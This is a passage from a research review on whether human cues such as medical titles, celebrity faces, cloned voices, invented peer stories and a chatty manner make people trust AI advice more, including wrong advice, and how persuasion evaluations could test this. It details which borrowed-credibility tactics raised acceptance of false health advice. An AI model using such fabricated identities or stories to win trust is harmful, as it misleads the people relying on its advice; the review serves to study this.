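In the German research on flu vaccination, however, arguments with an AI label received lower ratings than the same arguments without one, and the ChatGPT note in the workplace emails made them less persuasive. These effects may not extend to people's choices. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) reports that naming the source slightly changed how people rated health messages but did not significantly change how they ranked them.

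These findings may be compatible, because people who see no label still guess at a source. Someone who reads an email from a colleague assumes that the colleague wrote it, so a note that ChatGPT was used can only lower its credibility. Someone reading an unsigned comment in 2026 may well suspect that an AI wrote it, and a "human" label could then make it more credible. That would explain why participants in the fallacy experiment trusted unlabeled commenters about as little as those identified as AI (2.83 and 2.93 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for humans).

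If this is right, a human title should help an AI most where it stops people from realising that they are dealing with an AI. In support of this, Nahar and colleagues found that fallacious comments labelled "written by human with AI assistance" scored as well as those credited to a human alone, while those credited to an AI with human assistance scored nearly as badly as those credited to an AI alone. Participants took the first label to mean that an AI had polished a person's ideas, and the second to mean that a person had refined an AI's ideas. The joint label used by Reis and colleagues was of the second kind, since their second experiment described it as a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. That may be why mentioning the doctor helped so little.

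The "AI nurse" title had no benefit on average, but it may have appealed to people who distrust medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured this distrust with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more strongly participants agreed with these statements, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, although the correlation was weak (0.18). They showed no such preference for ChatGPT, and they thought the human nurse was somewhat less trustworthy. These people may find a medical title more appealing when it belongs to an AI than when it belongs to a human.

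## How far a familiar face or voice transfers trust

Unlike a medical title, which implies knowledge of medicine, a familiar face or voice implies no particular knowledge. It can make an AI system's answers more believable only if people extend some of their trust in the person to the system. Participants in the celebrity-twin experiments seem to have done this with a digital Hugh Jackman, but decades of experiments on adverts suggest that this transfer of trust is small on average and varies widely.

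### What celebrities do for products

A meta-analysis of celebrity endorsement pooled 46 experiments with 10,357 participants. Across all outcomes, from noticing an advert to intending to buy, the average effect of using a celebrity was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.17), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

Opposite effects can cancel out in such an average, and here the result depended a lot on what the celebrity was compared with. The table shows the effect on people's attitude to the product.

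| Celebrity compared with | Effect on attitude (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Unknown model or athlete | −0.32 | −0.73 to 0.08 |
| Quality seal or award | −0.44 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Government employee | −0.45 | −1.01 to 0.12 |
| Another brand of the same kind of product | −0.58 | −1.16 to 0.01 |

The comparison between a celebrity and an unknown model in adverts is the closest to the celebrity-twin experiments, which also compared a famous figure with an anonymous one. In the adverts, the celebrity had no detectable advantage. However, almost all of the advertising experiments used print adverts or something similar, and a twin that talks and answers questions might do better.

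Quality seals outperform celebrity endorsements by nearly half a standard deviation, and preferring them is sensible when someone has actually tested the product. But if people have the same preference with AI, a forged certificate could mislead them more than an actor's cloned face or voice would.

The choice of celebrity mattered too. A statistical model fitted to the experiments predicts an effect of 0.90, compared with no endorsement, for a male actor who suits the product and appears with it without recommending it. The average person who saw that advert would like the product more than about 82% of those who saw it without him. The predicted effect is −0.96 for a female model who does not suit the product and openly recommends it, so people would like the product less than if she were left out. These are the most extreme predictions, and few real campaigns would reach either.

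Celebrity endorsements worked better when the celebrity suited the product, as the match-up hypothesis predicts, and when the product was unfamiliar, as many AI services still are. Silent endorsements worked better than spoken ones, perhaps because an open recommendation reminds people that someone is selling to them. An assistant with an actor's face is closer to a silent endorsement, at least until it recommends something.

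Social media fame works about as well as traditional fame. A more recent meta-analysis compared influencers with traditional celebrities in 23 experiments with 5,401 participants and found a difference of only 0.07 in the influencers' favour (−0.16 to 0.30). Influencers with very large followings did better than celebrities by 0.33, and those with small followings did worse by 0.46. Only four experiments tested small influencers, though, and three of those came from the same paper.

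The influencer research also gives a rough estimate of how much credibility adds to persuasion. In the seven experiments that measured it, an influencer who seemed one standard deviation more credible than the celebrity was more persuasive by an extra 0.22. The experimenters did not assign credibility at random, so something else about the more credible influencers may explain this. "Persuasive" here means that people liked a brand or intended to buy it. Neither meta-analysis tested whether a familiar face makes a false statement more believable.

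### Recognising a voice without trusting it

AI can now copy a voice well enough for most listeners to recognise its owner. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, point out that earlier studies tested only whether listeners could tell if a voice was real, not whether they could identify the speaker. In their own tests, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

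*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects of a familiar voice. The weakest is recognition, or identity activation, in which the voice reminds listeners of the speaker and what they know about that person. In trait transfer, listeners also attribute some of the speaker's qualities to a virtual character that has the voice. In person reconstruction, the voice brings back their whole impression of the speaker, and they judge the character much as they would judge that person. Borrowed credibility requires at least trait transfer, and it has to involve the right traits, since seeming as outgoing as someone's favourite vlogger does not make a character more believable.

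In two experiments in Germany, Kuch and colleagues asked participants to rate, from memory, a person they knew. Participants then watched a virtual character say the same words in two cloned voices, that person's and a stranger's. For each quality, the researchers calculated the distance between the person's rating and the character's. If a student rated her lecturer 6 out of 7 for likability, and rated the character 4 with the lecturer's voice and 3 with the stranger's, the distances would be 2 and 3. The smaller distance with the lecturer's voice would count as evidence of transfer.

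| | Students | Followers of online creators |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 65 |
| Familiar voice | Their lecturer's | A content creator's |
| Length of clip | About 14 seconds | About 43 seconds |
| Ratings closer to the person with the familiar voice | Likability (distance 1.96 against 2.56), agreeableness (1.28 against 1.74) | Extraversion (1.02 against 1.19) |
| No significant difference | Competence, four other personality traits | Competence, likability, trust, four other personality traits |

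The familiar voice made no significant difference to competence or trust, the measures closest to the two parts of source credibility, though the researchers did not ask the students about trust. The effects they did find are fragile. Likability and agreeableness moved closer only among the students, and extraversion only among the followers. The followers' ratings involved eight separate tests, and if a voice had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. None of the three positive results would survive a strict correction for the number of tests.

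The followers' written comments mentioned recognising the creator's voice 17 times, often with remarks on how it differed from the original. Five comments called the stranger's voice natural or pleasant, compared with one for the creator's. Kuch and colleagues suggest that listeners compare a familiar voice with the real person's, and so start checking the copy for faults. Followers also complained about the character's stiff face, whichever voice it had. When they wrote about distrust, they mostly mentioned statements they thought were wrong, which suggests that at least some of them were judging what the character said.

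The null result for trust doesn't rule out an effect of the familiar voice on trust, because distance measures how similar the character seems to the person, not how much people trust the character. If a follower rated the creator's trustworthiness at 4, and the character's at 3 with the stranger's voice and 5 with the creator's, the creator's voice would have raised trust by two points, but the distance would be 1 in both cases. A smaller distance also may not mean that the character seemed more like the person. Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) caution in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, an earlier account of the same experiments, that it may reflect people's uncertainty about their ratings.

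### Trusting one's own voice

*Digital Lyrebirds*, by Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray, reports a clearer effect, measured by what people did with money rather than by their questionnaire answers, although the cloned voice was the participant's own.

Eyal Zamir explains the game in a review for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship. A participant could keep $1.25 or hand it to a partner. The partner could then take $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die, which paid the participant $3.50 on any number except one. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have handed it over if she thought the partner was at least 43% likely to roll. The researchers had voice samples from a consent statement that participants read out over the phone. Before deciding, each participant heard a message from the partner in either a clone of the participant's own voice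 or a random voice. The researchers told half the participants that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was another player.

People who heard their own voice were significantly more likely to hand over the money. Telling them the partner was an AI made no detectable difference. However, Zamir notes that nobody told participants the AI was imitating them, and that knowing this might have changed their decisions.

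Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, a conference paper from 2022, give figures for an earlier version with 1,118 participants. Overall, 75.4% trusted the partner. The share was highest, at 89.5%, among those who heard their own voice and knew that the partner was an AI. The paper's statistical model implies roughly these shares for each type of message, with and without disclosure combined:

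| Message from the partner | Share who trusted the partner |
|---|---|
| Clone of the participant's voice | 86% |
| Written text | 82% |
| Standard computer voice | 79% |
| No message | 68% |

The clone did significantly better than the standard voice, but not significantly better than plain text. Cloning may therefore have removed a drawback of computer speech without making the message more convincing than text. The standard voice was also male, so for women the clone differed from it in gender as well as in similarity to their own voice. In a follow-up with 666 people that added random voices, participants were again more likely to trust a voice whose acoustic features were closer to their own.

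In this earlier version, the AI always rolled the die, so people were right to trust it, and the clone led them to do so more often. The experiment shows that a voice can increase trust, but not whether people would have been as quick to trust a partner that was going to cheat them.

The contrast with Kuch's experiments is smaller than it first appears. People tend to trust those who resemble them, so a listener's own voice can gain trust even if they don't recognise it. The effect of a lecturer's voice depends on what the listener knows about the lecturer, which may include reasons for doubt. Schanke's participants also heard a voice without a face, whereas Kuch's saw a stiff animated character that may not have suited the voice.

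Other research supports the effect of similarity. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) includes an interview with the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun, whose team measured how closely entrepreneurs' voices matched those of the investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*. The team found that similar voices persuade more, even after accounting for gender and pitch. It had no recordings of investors on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so it measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average human voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds more familiar. That substitute is questionable, because Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us* describes online experiments in which people found AI voices similar to their own more trustworthy and likeable, but not an AI voice designed to sound average.

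Hyun says that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge what they hear. She treats celebrities separately because people often recognise their voices at once and already have opinions about them. Her results may therefore be useful for predicting what an unknown voice could do in a sales call, but they are a poor guide to what a film star's voice would do for a chatbot.

### Feeling that one knows a media figure

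Followers of an online creator may hear her voice more often than a close friend's. Psychologists use the term parasocial interaction for the connection people feel with a media figure who usually doesn't know they exist. Over months or years, it can grow into a parasocial attachment, with some of the warmth and loyalty of a friendship. This attachment may explain why actors outperformed models and musicians in the endorsement experiments, since viewers see and hear actors for hours, often in the same role.

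If attachment transfers trust, Kuch's followers should have been good candidates. The researchers had checked that they knew the creator's real name as well as the stage name and had watched something by the creator in the past three months. But someone can pass that test without being fond of the creator, and the researchers did not measure attachment. The voice may have strongly affected a few devoted fans without noticeably changing the average.

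People can also form such a connection with a figure not based on a real person. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study of an invented influencer by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston. Participants knew she was AI-generated, and those who trusted her more, liked her more or found her more useful also felt a stronger parasocial connection with her. That connection was strongly associated with accepting AI influencers and intending to buy what they promoted.

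These findings are associations, so feeling connected to the influencer may have led people to trust her, or trust may have come first. The study also recorded reactions to only one endorsement, which is too little exposure for an attachment to form. Still, the influencer had no real person's reputation to borrow and had never used the products. Her appeal fits the view that AI can win trust without a human identity, although she had a human face and manner, unlike a plain chatbot.

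Mundel advises brands to give an AI influencer a story, because consumers may otherwise struggle to judge whether to trust its recommendations. But a made-up life story would give them no better basis for judging. For example, a story about years of struggling with acne would give the influencer's recommendation of a skin cream the credibility of a real patient's, even though the influencer never had acne.

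An AI that talks back could strengthen the attachment. A fan of a television actor knows, on reflection, that the actor has never heard of her. But the actor's digital twin can use her name and remember her last question, so the conversation feels mutual even though the actor takes no part in it. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether months of such conversations would make them believe more of what the twin told them.

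### What better clones would change

Kuch and colleagues' null results might reflect poor clones, small samples or a real limit on how much trust a voice can transfer. The samples were so small that the tests could easily have missed a small effect. With 65 people, a one-sided test would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about half the time, and with 17 people about a fifth of the time. A large effect on trust is unlikely, at least as Kuch and colleagues measured it.

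The clones are harder to judge because the researchers did not ask participants how natural each voice sounded. Evidence from strangers' voices suggests that a clone can sound good without sounding like the original. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 non-native speakers of English and copied their voices with three systems, including one from the same family that Kuch and colleagues used for the online creators. The 177 listeners, who did not know which clips were real, rated the clones as warmer (2.8 against 2.4 out of 5), more authoritative and more human-like than the originals, and said they would trust instructions from the clones more.

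The clones also had more standard accents than the original speakers, and software was less able to tell one speaker from another. The listeners all spoke only English, so the weaker foreign accents may partly explain why they trusted the clones more. The gain in trust might be smaller for clones of native English speakers.

This could help explain Kuch's results. Only someone who knows the speaker can hear what the clone is missing, so a stranger just hears a pleasant voice. Kuch's experiments also cloned the stranger's voice, so any general polish from the software would have helped both voices and created no difference between them. A company that wants a trustworthy-sounding assistant may not need a voice that people recognize, since cloning software can make an unknown speaker sound more trustworthy.

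More faithful clones would remove the faults that distract familiar listeners, and *Digital Lyrebirds* found that the effect of a cloned voice grew with the clarity and quality of the audio. A matching face should also help. Kuch and colleagues think that voice, appearance and behaviour may have to fit together before a familiar voice affects how people judge a character. The celebrity twins came closer to that fit because they had the star's face, which may be one reason they got higher ratings. Hyun suspects that a voice becomes creepy when it is too close to the listener's own, but her experiments did not reach that point.

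Even a perfect copy of a voice might transfer little trust to a character that listeners know is artificial. A student can recognise her lecturer's voice and still see no reason to think the character knows what the lecturer knows. The greater danger from better cloning is that listeners will think they are hearing the real person. Nautilus reports that Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother, wired $5,400 to a caller after he played her a recording of what sounded like her daughter in a panic. She had no idea that a machine might be involved. A listener in that situation applies everything she already believes about the person to the voice, so no trust has to transfer to an artificial character.

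Fear of such calls may lead people to doubt genuine voices. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports on a large listening game in which people correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips, about the same as in 2021. They correctly identified only 64.1% of real clips, a significant decline. If half of all clips were fake, about 31% of the clips that players accepted as real would be fake. The players knew that some clips were fake and were listening for them, but a parent who answers the phone at work usually isn't listening for a fake.

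## Whether human cues lead people to accept wrong advice

A cue that increases trust does little harm if it leads people to accept more right advice but no more wrong advice. Most experiments on titles, faces and voices cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not vary whether the advice was correct. Only an experiment that varies both the cue and the correctness of the advice can show whether the cue lowers discernment, the gap between how often people accept right and wrong advice. Few researchers have run one, and the clearest results come from community health workers in Rajasthan, India.

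### Four voices for the same health advice

Nearly a million women in rural India work as Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, who support mothers and newborns in their own communities after limited training. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs mock-ups of WhatsApp chats in which a health worker asked a question and a chatbot answered. The women had 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

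The chatbot had four voices, which gave the same health information but differed in name, picture and wording. For example, the neutral voice gave only the rule for when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The peer-statistics voice added that 84% of ASHAs in the area followed it. The peer-story voice credited the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area", and the official voice cited the health department's guidelines. The researchers had invented these attributions and told the workers so at the end.

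The workers first compared the voices in pairs, with each voice appearing in 61 comparisons. The peer-story voice won 53 of them, the peer-statistics voice 36, the neutral voice 22 and the official voice 11. Workers said the peer-story voice felt like a colleague who would not judge them. One said she stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her over a typing mistake in front of 15 other ASHAs.

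Each worker then read four more chats and said whether she would follow the advice in them. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had clear answers in the official protocol. The other two were "high-ambiguity" questions, where the protocol clashed with what was practical. In one, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family resisted. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

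Wadhwa and colleagues scored each voice on what they call calibrated trust, which is discernment under another name:

calibrated trust = Pr(follow | correct advice) − Pr(follow | incorrect advice)

Pr(follow | correct advice) is the share of correct answers that workers said they would follow. A perfect score is 100 points, and a negative score means workers followed wrong advice more often than correct advice.

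| Voice | Clear questions: right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust | Ambiguous questions: right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Peer statistics | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Peer story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100% | −6.2 |
| Official | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

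These percentages are based on very few answers. The 9.1%, for instance, is one wrong answer out of 11. Combining both kinds of question gives steadier figures. Workers followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers in the peer-story voice (94%), compared with 18 of 33 in the neutral voice (55%). They followed right answers about equally often, at 86% and 84%. The invented colleague increased acceptance of wrong advice by about 40 percentage points and of right advice by about 2.

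Suppose a chatbot with these acceptance rates is right nine times out of ten. Over 1,000 answers, switching from the neutral voice to the peer-story voice would lead workers to follow about 15 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones.

The statistical support for this is moderate. On the clear questions, the peer-story voice significantly increased acceptance of wrong advice (p = 0.025), but the drop in calibrated trust was not significant (p = 0.095). The paper reports the same test results for the ambiguous questions, but they match only the counts from the clear ones. A rough calculation from all the answers gives a 38-point drop in calibrated trust, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 65, but it treats each worker's several answers as independent.

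The official voice also had no real authority behind it, yet it improved workers' discernment, significantly so on the clear questions (p = 0.040). Workers still followed about 90% of its correct advice, so it cannot simply have made them suspicious of everything. This is some evidence against the view that a borrowed credential makes people believe whatever comes with it.

### Why the official voice made workers check

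Wadhwa and colleagues' explanation, based on interviews, is that the official voice interrupted a habit. A friendly answer to a routine question felt like a colleague agreeing, and one worker described her response as "just a quick yes". A formal answer was unfamiliar in a chat. Another worker, who already knew the right answer, said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared", which is how she noticed the mistake. On ambiguous questions, the formal tone reminded workers of their training, including the parts that are hard to follow in practice.

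The peer-story voice had the opposite effect when workers were unsure. The chatbot told one woman that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused. But it added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she agreed, thinking it might be a new rule.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Someone trained on the health department's guidelines can recognise a false account of them more easily than she can reject a story about what a colleague did. In the childbirth example, the wrong official answer was that the guidelines tell workers not to insist. The wrong peer answer was a story about an ASHA who had stopped counselling a family, which could well have happened even though it was bad practice. The researchers did not record how long workers took or whether they looked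 anything up, so the interviews are the only evidence that the official voice led to more checking.

Under either explanation, the benefit depends on the audience knowing the guidelines. A patient who reads a false claim about official guidelines may slow down too, but she has nothing to compare it with. There is a little evidence that the audience matters. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people one of two health-search assistants that differed in warmth and formality. They found that the assistant's effect on checking depended on how well people understood health information.

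The workers' trust in colleagues was reasonable. As Wadhwa et al. point out, other ASHAs are often a better guide than a distant protocol to which steps a family will accept. A real colleague also has to face the people she advises, while the chatbot borrowed her credibility without being answerable to anyone in the village.

### When wrong advice sounds like a doctor

Patients seldom have a health worker's training, and they may expect the wrong things from a doctor. Many Indian doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds, against the guidelines. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) tested how people would react to a chatbot that followed the guidelines. The 200 participants worked at a large campus in Bangalore, in jobs ranging from driver to researcher.

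The first 100 participants read pairs of chats about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One then recommended the guideline treatment, such as rest and fluids for the cold, while the other prescribed an unnecessary drug or injection. The participants said which chatbot's advice they would accept.

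A majority of participants (54%) chose the overprescribing chatbot at least two times out of three, but that majority could easily be due to chance. The gap between education levels was larger, with 72% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12 preferring the overprescribing chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

Some participants said the overprescriber sounded like a doctor, and others called it smarter, more human or more empathetic, but the two chatbots differed only in the treatment they recommended. The study therefore can't show that a doctor-like manner leads people to accept wrong advice. If anything, a familiar prescription made the chatbot seem like a doctor.

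The other 100 participants compared the overprescriber with a chatbot that gave the guideline advice plus a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85% preferred the correct chatbot. This suggests that explanations persuade people, but the researchers attached them only to correct advice, and a confident false explanation of why a cold needs antibiotics might have worked just as well. A few participants didn't want explanations. One who preferred the overprescriber said of such chatbots, "If it is a technology, it will not say wrong things".

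### A chatty manner

A chatbot can also seem human without claiming to be a doctor or a colleague. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 adults try a health assistant that gave everyone false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

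*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, adds that all participants saw a scripted conversation with an assistant called Aida. The chattier version of Aida greeted them, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. People trusted this version more and found it less cold and mechanical, though they did not think it more accurate or objective.

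Aida gave no correct advice, so the experiment can't show whether its chatty manner made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The same manner might have raised trust in correct advice as much or more. The experiment also measured trust and credibility, not whether people would have chosen ginger over chemotherapy.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to check Aida's claims. A small warning icon had little effect, but people who pressed a button to verify the information found it less credible. Half of the 122 people who could choose whether to press the button did so. Every check exposed a falsehood, so it is unclear whether regularly checking answers would also reduce trust in true ones.

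Yazan and colleagues tested how a chatbot's warmth affects agreement with its answers. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" added. These additions raised the odds of agreement by similar amounts for right and wrong answers.

Discernment is measured in percentage points, so it can change even when the odds of accepting right and wrong answers rise by a similar factor. Suppose people accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and warmth doubles the odds of both. Acceptance rises to 89% and 57%, so discernment falls from 40 points to 32. If they start at 50% and 10%, the same doubling takes them to 67% and 18%, and discernment rises from 40 points to about 48. The odds alone therefore don't show whether warmth made people less discerning.

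The two chatbots also differed only mildly in warmth. Participants rated the warm one 5.7 out of 7 and the supposedly neutral one 4.8. A comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a larger effect.

### Stated expertise and visible mistakes

Schmidt's (2026) University of Central Florida dissertation, *Source Credibility and Chatbots*, tested a more direct claim to expertise. In three experiments, participants talked to a chatbot that made both true and false statements, then judged which were true. The chatbot then corrected its false statements, and participants took a second test.

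In the first experiment, Schmidt told participants how accurate the chatbot was and what its training had covered. Both significantly affected how often they believed it. In the second, it made no clear difference whether the chatbot used voice or text, or seemed male, female or neither. In the third, a history of errors also affected belief.

Participants often believed the misinformation. Because the study also included true statements, it could show whether people became worse at telling true from false. But Schmidt's summary reports only the overall effects on belief and does not show whether stated expertise increased belief in the false statements more than in the true ones. Some of the added belief may also have been sensible. Unlike a borrowed title, a correct statement that a chatbot is 90% accurate gives people the information they need to judge how much to trust it.

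The result for past errors is compatible with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where students without feedback hardly adjusted to an adviser that was always wrong. People can hold a mistake against an adviser only if they know about it, and Schmidt's participants knew because the chatbot corrected itself.

Visible mistakes may reduce trust in a human-looking system more than in a plain one. *Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) compared a click-through interface with a digital human, an AI agent that looks and acts very much like a person. People trusted the digital human more when neither made errors, but errors damaged trust in the digital human more than in the interface.

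The experiments on celebrity twins found that a famous face made people more forgiving of errors, but they compared celebrities with other agents, not with a menu of buttons. A human form may raise people's expectations, and fondness for a celebrity may make them more forgiving when those expectations aren't met. Mücksch and colleagues measured trust but did not test whether people acted on wrong advice. If trust in the digital human started higher, it could fall further and still match or exceed trust in the plain interface.

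### Which cues harm discernment

Each row of the table compares a system that has the cue with a plainer version of the same system, if the researchers tested one. The changes for the health workers combine the clear and ambiguous questions.

| Cue | Who took part | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's story (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 61 Indian health workers | Fell by about 38 points |
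| Statistics about colleagues (Wadhwa and colleagues) | The same workers | Fell by about 19 points, which could be chance |
| Health department's voice (Wadhwa and colleagues) | The same workers | Rose by about 52 points |
| Warm style (Yazan and colleagues) | 199 adults recruited online | Unclear; agreement rose with wrong answers and probably with right ones |
| Stated expertise (Schmidt) | Participants in a chatbot experiment | Unclear; overall belief changed |
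| Chatty manner (Liao and Sundar) | 477 adults | Cannot tell; all the advice was wrong |
| Human appearance (Mücksch and colleagues) | Users in an online experiment | Cannot tell; the outcome was trust |
| Doctor-like manner (Raghunath and colleagues) | 200 adults in Bangalore | Cannot tell; the manner did not vary |

The colleague's story is the only human cue with fairly good evidence that it leads people to accept wrong advice, and that evidence comes only from experienced health workers in one part of India. The effect was large and the researchers assigned the voices at random, so chance or bias is a less likely explanation. But the workers read static chats and said what they would do without a patient in front of them, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

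In the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a "human" label helped only the bad arguments. This suggests that the problem extends beyond Rajasthan, although the American participants were rating logic rather than deciding what to believe.

None of these experiments establishes that a doctor's title or a celebrity's face, the cues that cause the most public worry, makes people less discerning. The official voice in Rajasthan is the closest to a title, and it helped. I would not expect the same result among patients who can't recognise a false guideline, but no experiment here gave patients both right and wrong advice with and without a medical title.

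The health workers liked the peer-story voice most and the official voice least, so a developer who chose the voice they preferred would have picked the one that misled them most. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using a friendly voice while a worker explores a topic and an official one when she is about to decide on a dose or a referral. They also propose combining the two, with a story about Radhika followed by a reference to the guidelines. They have not tested either idea. If the advice were wrong, the reference might prompt a worker to check it, or the story might already have convinced her.

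## How persuasion evaluations can test for borrowed credibility

A randomized experiment could show whether a doctor's title makes patients worse at telling right advice from wrong. AI developers and governments already run large enough experiments, called persuasion evaluations, to measure how much a model can change people's minds. The largest ones compare models, instructions and human persuaders, but don't vary who seems to be speaking.

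### How a persuasion evaluation works

A participant rates how much she agrees with a claim, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to a conversation with a persuader or to a control conversation about something unrelated, and afterwards she rates the claim again. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among participants who talked to the persuader and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two increases, which is 10 points.

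Researchers need the control conversation because ratings also drift for reasons other than persuasion. People may think harder about a question the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to find. Adjusting for the first ratings makes the estimated effect more precise. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first ones, the adjustment cuts the standard deviation to 18, and the experiment needs little more than a third as many people for the same precision.

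To test a source cue, researchers would add another group, or "arm", that talks to the same persuader with a face or title attached. The cue's effect is the difference between the shifts in the two persuasion arms. Researchers also need the control arm to compare the cue's effect with the persuader's, because a title that adds 2 points matters more when the persuader shifts people by 3 points than when it shifts them by 13.

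### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four persuasion experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

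The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to supply information, the strategy that worked best in the 2025 levers study. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals.

| Human persuaders | Their shift, relative to control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
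| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

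The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

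In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects on attitudes mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

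Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants which they thought it was, because most people took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Many participants probably guessed that it was an AI, because it could write 294 words in a second. Participants rated how human-like their partner seemed, and the slowed-down AI scored 7.5 points higher than the normal one but persuaded less. Seeming more human evidently did not make up for giving less information, but the experiment changed both at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of seeming human.

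Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up", and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people already discern this little, a title cannot reduce their discernment much. The harm would appear mainly as people believing everything the AI said more, which is one reason to report total acceptance alongside discernment.

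### What a known face or title could change

Communicating through a text box removed signs of credibility from the humans as well as the AI. A canvasser on a doorstep has a face, a voice and often a charity's badge. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor who messages her own patients. The doctor's real title might close the gap, but an AI that borrowed the title would gain the same advantage and keep its speed.

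Earlier experiments differ widely on how much a borrowed identity would add. Ballot and colleagues found a 5.9-point advantage for a supposed human, which would increase the AI's 12.9-point effect by almost half. Few people would notice the addition if it were only 1 point, as in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

The effect of a title may also depend on how many claims the AI makes. A participant who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes may find their number so convincing that the title adds nothing, or she may give up on checking them and rely on the title instead. Researchers could test this by adding a title to both the normal AI and the slowed-down one.

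The follow-up survey could also test the effect of a reminder. In Kelman and Hovland's 1953 experiment, a credible source regained its advantage when the researchers reminded people who had spoken. Showing half the participants the AI's face again before they answer would test whether the face's influence fades more slowly when users see it every day.

None of this would measure how a face affects whether people listen at all. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion. People in experiments talk to the AI because researchers pay them. A film star's face may have most of its effect earlier, when someone decides which app to open. An evaluation could measure this by letting participants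 choose between assistants and leave whenever they like.

### What the laboratories and the UK institute test

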